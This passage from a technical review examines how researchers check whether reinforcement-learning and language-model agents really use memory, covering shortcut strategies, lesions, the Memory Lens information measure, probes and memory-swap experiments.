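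An agent can also fail a memory task because the parts that don't require memory are too hard. Cherepanov and colleagues checked for this in their 32 robot tasks by giving all the hidden information to an agent without memory, which learned to solve every task. But this agent also received exact measurements instead of camera images, so an agent that fails with images may have trouble with seeing as well as remembering.

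Tests of language models can include a similar check. *Ground Truth First* (2026) required a model with access to the complete text to answer each of 220 questions before the question became part of the test, and 215 passed. The other five failed because their only evidence was something written by a third party, such as an email from a relative, and the model declined to state it as fact.

Changing only what the agent can see helps show which memory strategies a task allows. *Remember what you did?* (2026) describes a set of block-pushing tasks with the same physics but different hidden information. Tao and colleagues look for "memory improvability", a gap in performance between agents that get more information about the state and agents that get less. They use Battleship to show which comparison is fair. One agent sees only whether its last shot hit, another sees a record of all its shots,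 and a third also sees the ships. An agent with a good memory should be able to match the second but not the third, because it can't remember ships it has never hit.

In their study of ten Atari-style games, Wang and colleagues used the fully visible versions to break down an agent's score:

score with hidden information = score without memory in the visible game + memory bias − observability gap

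The memory bias is the change in score when an agent in the visible game is given memory it doesn't need. The observability gap is how much the score of the agent with memory then drops when part of the game is hidden. Two memory networks, GDN and MinGRU, scored almost the same with hidden information (0.469 and 0.471), but GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias 0.091 more negative. GDN was better at working out what was hidden, but problems unrelated to the missing information cancelled this advantage.

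### Memory tests that agents solved without memory

An agent can get a respectable score on a memory task by guessing. *Memory before Goal* (2026) describes six tasks in which a humanoid robot has to act on an earlier cue. A controller without memory made choices at close to chance level but still succeeded 29.1% of the time, against 72.6% for the best controller with memory. *ReflexMem* (2026) reports that a robot system with its stored record of the task removed succeeded in 26% of episodes on average across the five *RMBench* tasks that need one past observation, and in 60% on one of them.

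An agent can sometimes beat chance without memory. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) gives the example of a card-matching game, in which an agent without memory can do better than a random player by avoiding cards that are already face up. The right baseline is therefore the best policy without memory.

Some agents can use a step count instead of memory. *Memory Gym* (2023) tested agents on a simplified task in which the full list of commands was always visible, so an agent only had to know its place in the list. An agent with no memory did badly, but one that could see the number of steps so far completed 9.6 commands on average. Agents that saw the last few frames completed about 4.7 or 7.3. In a path-finding task from the same set, seeing the last 16 frames was enough when the start and goal were visible.

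A task may also hide information that barely matters. One popular type of test hides either the speeds or the positions of a simulated walking robot. Tao and colleagues found that, more often than not, recurrent networks with part of this information did better than memoryless networks with all of it. If missing information were the main difficulty, the networks with all of it should have done better, so other properties of the networks evidently affected the scores more than the need to remember.

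Robot controllers that plan several actions at once provide the clearest example of a shortcut. Cherepanov and colleagues tested OpenVLA, a model that chooses actions from camera images and has no record of earlier steps. In one task, the robot sees a ball in one of three places for five steps. Cups then cover all three places, and the robot has to touch the cup covering the ball. In another task, the robot sees a coloured cube, which disappears, and later has to pick out the same colour.

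| Task | Guessing | OpenVLA, 4 actions at a time | OpenVLA, 8 actions at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball under one of 3 cups | 33% | 12% | 47% |
| 3 colours | 33% | 21% | 59% |
| 5 colours | 20% | 9% | 16% |
| 9 colours | 11% | 8% | 6% |

Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that the model can bypass memory by planning a whole movement while the cue is still visible. This makes sense for the ball, because the arm can start toward the right place before the cups appear. By the next decision, the arm's position may indicate where the ball was.

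The result with three colours is harder to explain. The cubes to choose from appear only at step 10, after the first eight actions have ended, so the model can't have been reaching for the right one during those actions. It may have moved its arm differently for each colour and then relied on the arm's position, but Cherepanov and colleagues do not report testing this.

They recommend including harder versions of each task to prevent such shortcuts, and OpenVLA did fail with five and nine colours. But their reinforcement-learning agent with an LSTM failed too, though it had beaten an agent without memory with three colours. The harder versions blocked the shortcut but were too hard to show whether the LSTM's memory helped.

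## How can an unintended memory strategy be detected?

Analysing a task can show which memory strategies would work, but only tests on a trained agent can show which one it uses. Some tests only record what the agent does, while others change its memory or surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes.

### Rewards, lesions and logs

Plotting each run's learning curve separately can reveal differences in strategy that an averaged curve hides. In Well World, the runs would fall into two groups because the one-bit strategy earns less than the intended one. Separate plots would not distinguish the strategies in Lloyd and colleagues' maze, where agents that remembered one cue could earn as much as agents that remembered both.

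A lesion shows different things depending on when the researcher makes it. Gorski and Laird switched off episodic memory throughout training, so their baseline shows how well an agent can learn the task without it. Lesioning a trained agent shows whether it has come to depend on its memory. The results can differ. In MemHarness, agents that lost their memory after training did better than agents that never had memory. Neither kind of lesion shows what the agent was using its memory for.

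If researchers can read a memory's contents, they can log them whenever the agent makes a choice, as Lloyd and colleagues did to classify their agents. A log shows what information the agent had, but not whether the agent acted on it. An agent might store the left cue on every trial and still turn left only because it is next to the left wall.

Researchers can't read a recurrent network's memory directly. Koul and colleagues reduced such networks to finite-state machines and checked their method on tasks where they knew the right answer. They trained networks by imitation to name a hidden mode at every step. In one version the network needed only the current observation, in another it had to count steps, and in a third it had to use both the observation and the count. In 11 of 12 cases, the extracted machine was the smallest one that could do the task. The remaining machine scored 98% but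 had 50 states instead of 10.

Recognising strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s takes four states, but one machine extracted from a network trained on this task had 115 states and was 96% accurate. A machine that copies a network almost perfectly can therefore make the network seem to use much more memory than it does.

### Measuring memory use from behaviour

*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) aims to measure how much memory an agent uses just by watching it. The method treats the agent as a black box, so it could in principle also apply to animals and people. If an agent uses its memory, its past should help an observer predict its next action, even when the observer can already see what the agent currently sees.

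They write X_t for the observation at step t, A_t for the action, and Z_t for the whole step, which consists of the observation, the action and the reward. They then calculate a series of values:

M₀ = I(A_t ; X_t)

M₁ = I(A_t ; Z_{t−1} | X_t)

M₂ = I(A_t ; Z_{t−2} | X_t, Z_{t−1})

and so on. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". M₁ is therefore how much the previous step helps to predict the action once the observer knows the current observation, and M₂ is how much the step before that adds. With a memoryless policy, every value after M₀ is 0. Suppose instead that an agent in a T-maze saw the cue ten steps before the junction and always turns correctly. At the junction, M₁₀ is 1 bit, and the values for the steps in between are 0.

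To estimate these values, Dann and colleagues count how often each combination of steps and actions occurs in recorded behaviour. They convert the counts into entropies (H), which measure uncertainty, and combine them:

I(A ; B | C) = H(A, C) + H(B, C) − H(A, B, C) − H(C)

With limited data, the result can be above 0 even for a memoryless agent. Many histories occur only once or twice, so they seem to predict whichever action happened to follow. To allow for this, Dann and colleagues use a permutation test. They replace each action they are trying to predict with a random one, drawn according to how often the agent chose each action overall, and recalculate the result. They do this 100 times and count the memory use as significant if the original result is at least as high as the 95th recalculated result, in ascending order.

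The random actions ignore the current observation as well as the past, so the test compares the agent with one that reacts to nothing, rather than one that only lacks memory. Random actions also vary more after a given observation, which makes accidental patterns more likely. The test is therefore probably more likely to miss weak memory use than to detect memory use that isn't there.

### Why the total is a lower bound

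Dann and colleagues also prove that the sum M₁ + M₂ + … sets a minimum for the memory that any agent would need to behave this way. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an agent with K possible memory states produces the behaviour. At each step, it works out its new memory state from the old one and what has just happened.
2. The values M₁, M₂ and so on add up to everything that the history reveals about the action beyond the current observation.
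3. The history can affect the action only through the memory state, so the memory state must supply all of this information.
4. A memory with K states can't supply more than log₂ K bits.

A total of 1 bit therefore requires at least two memory states, and 2 bits require at least four. The bound also holds if the analyst counts only certain moments, provided that the history and the current observation determine which moments those are. The analyst can thus focus on the choices where memory matters.

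The bound can be far below the true memory requirement, because a single action reveals only part of what an agent remembers. Suppose an agent has to memorise a random ten-digit number and dial it. Each key press reveals at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but storing the whole number takes about 33 bits.

### Memory use in 49 Atari games

Dann and colleagues applied the method to 49 Atari games. For each game, they trained a deep Q-network, which learns the values of actions from images of the screen, for 50 million steps. Every network received the last four frames, so it had a perfect memory of three earlier observations. The trained networks chose a random action 5% of the time. Dann and colleagues recorded each network playing its game 10,000 times, for up to 10,000 steps each time, and calculated M₀ to M₃ from all the steps together.

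The networks differed sharply in their memory use across the games, although they had the same design and the same four frames available. The paper does not explain why. The experiment shows how much of a short buffer each network used, so it does not test whether the method can find a strategy that depends on much older information.

The method can also miss memory that an agent uses, because it relies on undisturbed behaviour. In the floor-memory maze, where position alone predicted both agents' final turns, Memory Lens would probably give a value near 0 even for the agent that remembered the cue. That value would still be a valid bound, since an agent without memory can behave in nearly the same way when undisturbed.

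The measure in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) has the opposite weakness, because it counts the information about the past that a controller keeps, even if the controller never uses it. An agent that stored every observation but never used what it stored would score highly on this measure, but its Memory Lens values after M₀ would all be 0.

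### Measuring how far back an agent looks

Memory Lens works by counting repeated observations, so it does not extend easily to continuous sensor readings. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, avoid counting by calculating how much a small change in each past observation would change the network's later outputs. They summarise the result as an average:

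look-back = Σ w_t (T − t) / Σ w_t

Here T is the last step of the period being examined, and w_t is the average influence of the observation at step t on all later outputs. This can be calculated in a single pass through the network. Investigators who can't inspect the network's internals train another network on the same task and measure that instead, though the two networks may use memory differently.

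The look-back measure was tested on tasks where the agent had to output the observation from exactly k steps earlier. With a GRU, the measured look-back rose from 8.4 steps when k was 1 to 12.2 when k was 10. It increased with k, as it should, but was far too high for small k.

Part of the excess comes from the formula, which weights an observation by its influence on all later outputs (w_t) but uses its distance from the end of the period (T − t) rather than from the outputs it influenced. Over 50 steps, an agent that perfectly copied the previous observation would score 49 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/49), or about 10.9. The formula gives exactly k only when applied to the final output alone.

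Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also checked the measure by limiting trained agents to their last few observations. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole and can see everything it needs, an LSTM had a measured look-back of 9.6 steps but scored best when it could use only the current observation.

The measure works with continuous observations and gives a distance as well as a sign of memory use, but it does not provide a lower bound on memory. It may also miss the kind of flag that the Well World agents used, because a small change to an observation may not affect a firmly set flag, even if flipping the flag would reverse the agent's choice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

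### Information that is present but not used

If a probe can predict something about the past from a network's internal activity, that activity contains the information. But the probe can use any part of the activity, including parts that don't affect the agent's output.

An agent's memory might consist of two numbers, one recording the cue and the other the nearest wall. If the layer that chooses the turn gives the first number a weight of zero, a probe can still read the cue perfectly, but changing that number would never change the turn.

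To show that an agent uses the information, researchers have to edit it inside the network and check whether the agent acts differently. In the Sokoban experiments, editing the agent's plans to push boxes often changed its behavior, but editing its plans to move rarely did, although probes could read both. If an edit has no effect, the agent may still use the information, because the network may hold another copy that the researchers did not edit.

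An agent can also use information that it doesn't need, as the Pong policy did when it chose between equally good loops. Danesh and colleagues showed that this choice was unnecessary by removing it. Their map of the parts of the screen that most affected the choice did not reveal this, because it highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like evidence of sensible play. They learned less from their method in Atari games with some randomness, where different runs passed through many separate states and the machines were hard to interpret.

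### Swapping what the agent remembers

Erasing a memory removes both its content and any sign that something is stored, whereas swapping in the memory from a different episode removes only the correct content. *StreamFlow* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about videos this way, replacing each video's memory with one of the same size from another video. If erasing a memory harms an agent's performance but swapping it does not, the agent may be relying on the presence of a memory rather than its content, as it would under the one-bit strategy.

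*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies both tests to a language-model agent that learned by reinforcement learning to keep notes in files. The experimenters copied runs when the agent first lost its earlier context and had to rely on its notes, then continued each run with the original notes, blank notes, or notes swapped in from another task in the same environment. Averaged over four environments, blank notes lowered success by 14.1 percentage points and swapped notes by 11.5, so the agent depended mostly on what the notes contained.

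Blank and swapped notes had different effects in the shopping environment, though the average does not show this. Blank notes lowered success there by 29.4 points, while swapped notes lowered success by at most 16.7 points in any environment. Notes from the wrong shopping task therefore preserved at least 12.7 points of the benefit. They may have contained general advice about the shop, or the agent may have benefited from having any notes at all. Swapping in notes from an unrelated environment could help separate these explanations.

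Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found a pattern closer to the one-bit strategy. They tested four systems that give a language model full records of past tasks, short lessons drawn from them, or both. Removing the lessons from ReasoningBank, which provides only lessons, lowered its success on four types of web task. But success stayed close to its level with intact lessons, and was sometimes higher, when they corrupted the lessons, swapped in irrelevant ones, or filled the space with meaningless symbols. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a block of text may improve performance regardless of its content.

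Changing the full records had a much larger effect than changing the lessons. In a system for teams of agents, replacing one set of records with irrelevant ones lowered success on household tasks from 78.4% to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%.

These results do not prove that the models ignored the lessons. Zhao and colleagues also describe tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In one, an agent working out a refund did not open the order's details, because a lesson advised against it, and gave an incomplete answer. If good lessons help on some tasks and bad ones hurt on others, scrambling all of them may leave average success unchanged, even though the agent reads every one. Comparing individual actions would be a better test. The models were also not trained to use these memories, so the results are not an example of reinforcement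 learning producing a flag.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) argues that a changed action is weak evidence of memory use, since any disturbance might change what a robot does. A stronger test is whether the action changes in a predicted direction. The experimenters gave a robot the history of an episode with the opposite target, while keeping its current input the same. The robot then tended to go for the target in the swapped history, even though that was the wrong target for its own episode. Control tests indicated that the new content caused this, not the act of replacing the history. Timing also matters, because a robot may show no preference at first and commit to a target only later.

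*SReWAM* (2026) reports a weaker result for another robot controller. Across 971 matched episodes, the controller succeeded more often with its real memory than with an erased or swapped one in all four sets of tasks. But the experiment did not show that the differences were statistically significant.

### Changing the world or the task

If the agent keeps information in its surroundings, swapping its internal memory will have no effect, so the researcher has to alter the surroundings instead. Déletang and colleagues give a simple example of why observation may not be enough. Two simulated agents, one red and one blue, move left or right at the same moment, and one nearly always copies the other. An observer can't tell which is the leader. If the researcher forces the red agent to go left and the blue agent goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises from 50% to 82%.

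A simulator makes such tests easier because the researcher can replay from the same moment with only one thing changed. But the researcher has to know what to change. The push in the floor-memory maze worked because the experimenters already suspected that an agent might be using the nearest wall as its memory.

Changing the task can reveal a strategy that depends on some regularity in training. Adding a third cue, for instance, should cause more trouble for an agent that stores only one of two cues than for an agent that stores both. The researcher has to switch off learning during such a test, or the agent may change its strategy. A failure is hard to interpret, since an agent can do badly in an unfamiliar task for reasons unrelated to memory.

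### Applying the tests to Well World

The two strategies in Well World show how much the choice of test matters. The results below are predictions based on how the strategies work, not reported experimental results. They assume that the agent can see only whether it is thirsty, not how thirsty it is, and that it becomes thirsty ten steps after each drink.

| Test | Intended strategy | One-bit strategy | Separates them? |
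|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in each run | About 0.7 per action | About 0.5 per action | Yes, but without showing why |
| Lesion after training | Often fails to find water | Fails when its usual well is empty | No |
| Log of memory actions | Retrieves at the shelter, then advances | Retrieves at the empty well | Yes |
| Total information from history | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | Barely |
| Age of that information | Ten steps | One step | Yes |
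| Decoding the last well used from the stored record | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |
| Swapping the wells in recalled episodes | Goes to the empty well | No change | Yes |
| Keeping the water in the agent's usual well | Goes to the empty well | Finds water on every first trip | Yes |

The information values count only moves from the shelter to a well when the agent is thirsty. With the intended strategy, half of these moves are to each well, so the history supplies 1 bit. With the one-bit strategy, the agent makes three such moves over two bouts of thirst, two to Well 1 and one to Well 2. The history then supplies

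−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

For both values, the bound implies a memory with at least two states. Counting every outward action would lower the values to about 0.08 and 0.11 bits and reverse their order, because most actions in Well World don't require memory.

The strategies are easier to tell apart by the age of the information they use. An agent using the one-bit strategy needs to know only whether it left an empty well one step ago, while an agent using the intended strategy needs to know which well it left ten steps ago. An analyst who looked back only three steps, as in the Atari study, would find 0.92 bits for the one-bit strategy and none for the intended one, so it would seem that only the agents with the unintended strategy used memory.

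Swapping the recalled wells should harm only the intended strategy, but the substitute scene must be chosen carefully. At the empty well, an agent using the one-bit strategy has probably always recalled much the same scene. A different scene might match an entry in its table of values that it has never learned, and its behaviour could break down even though its strategy doesn't depend on which well it recalls. The direction of the mistake is therefore better evidence than a fall in reward, because an agent using the intended strategy should reliably go to the wrong well.

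### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests and use them to decide which interventions to try.

1. **Look at each run separately.** Plot its reward and log its memory actions. This can miss strategies that earn the same reward, and logs are useful only if people can interpret them.
2. **List the possible strategies.** Work out where their predictions differ. An analysis of the task can suggest some of them, but not those that depend on the agent's own habits.
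3. **Lesion the trained agent.** If reward falls, test what the memory contains. If it doesn't, look for information in the surroundings, although the agent may also have a backup that it uses only when something goes wrong.
4. **Measure how old the useful information is.** This narrows down what the agent might be remembering, but not where it keeps the information.
5. **Swap the memory's contents.** Use content that is familiar to the agent, and predict the mistake in advance. If nothing changes, the content may still matter at a different moment.
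6. **Alter the surroundings, then the task.** These tests can expose off-loading and reliance on regularities in training, but only if the researcher changes the right thing.

From the second step on, the results depend on the analyst's guesses. Swapping the wells in Well World could show that an agent ignores the content of its memories, but not what it uses instead. To confirm the one-bit strategy, the analyst could force a retrieval while the thirsty agent is at the shelter and has not yet tried a well. The agent should then go straight to Well 2. If the analyst blocks the retrieval at the empty well, the agent should return to the shelter and then go back to Well 1. The analyst would think of these tests only after suspecting that the act of retrieval was itself the signal.
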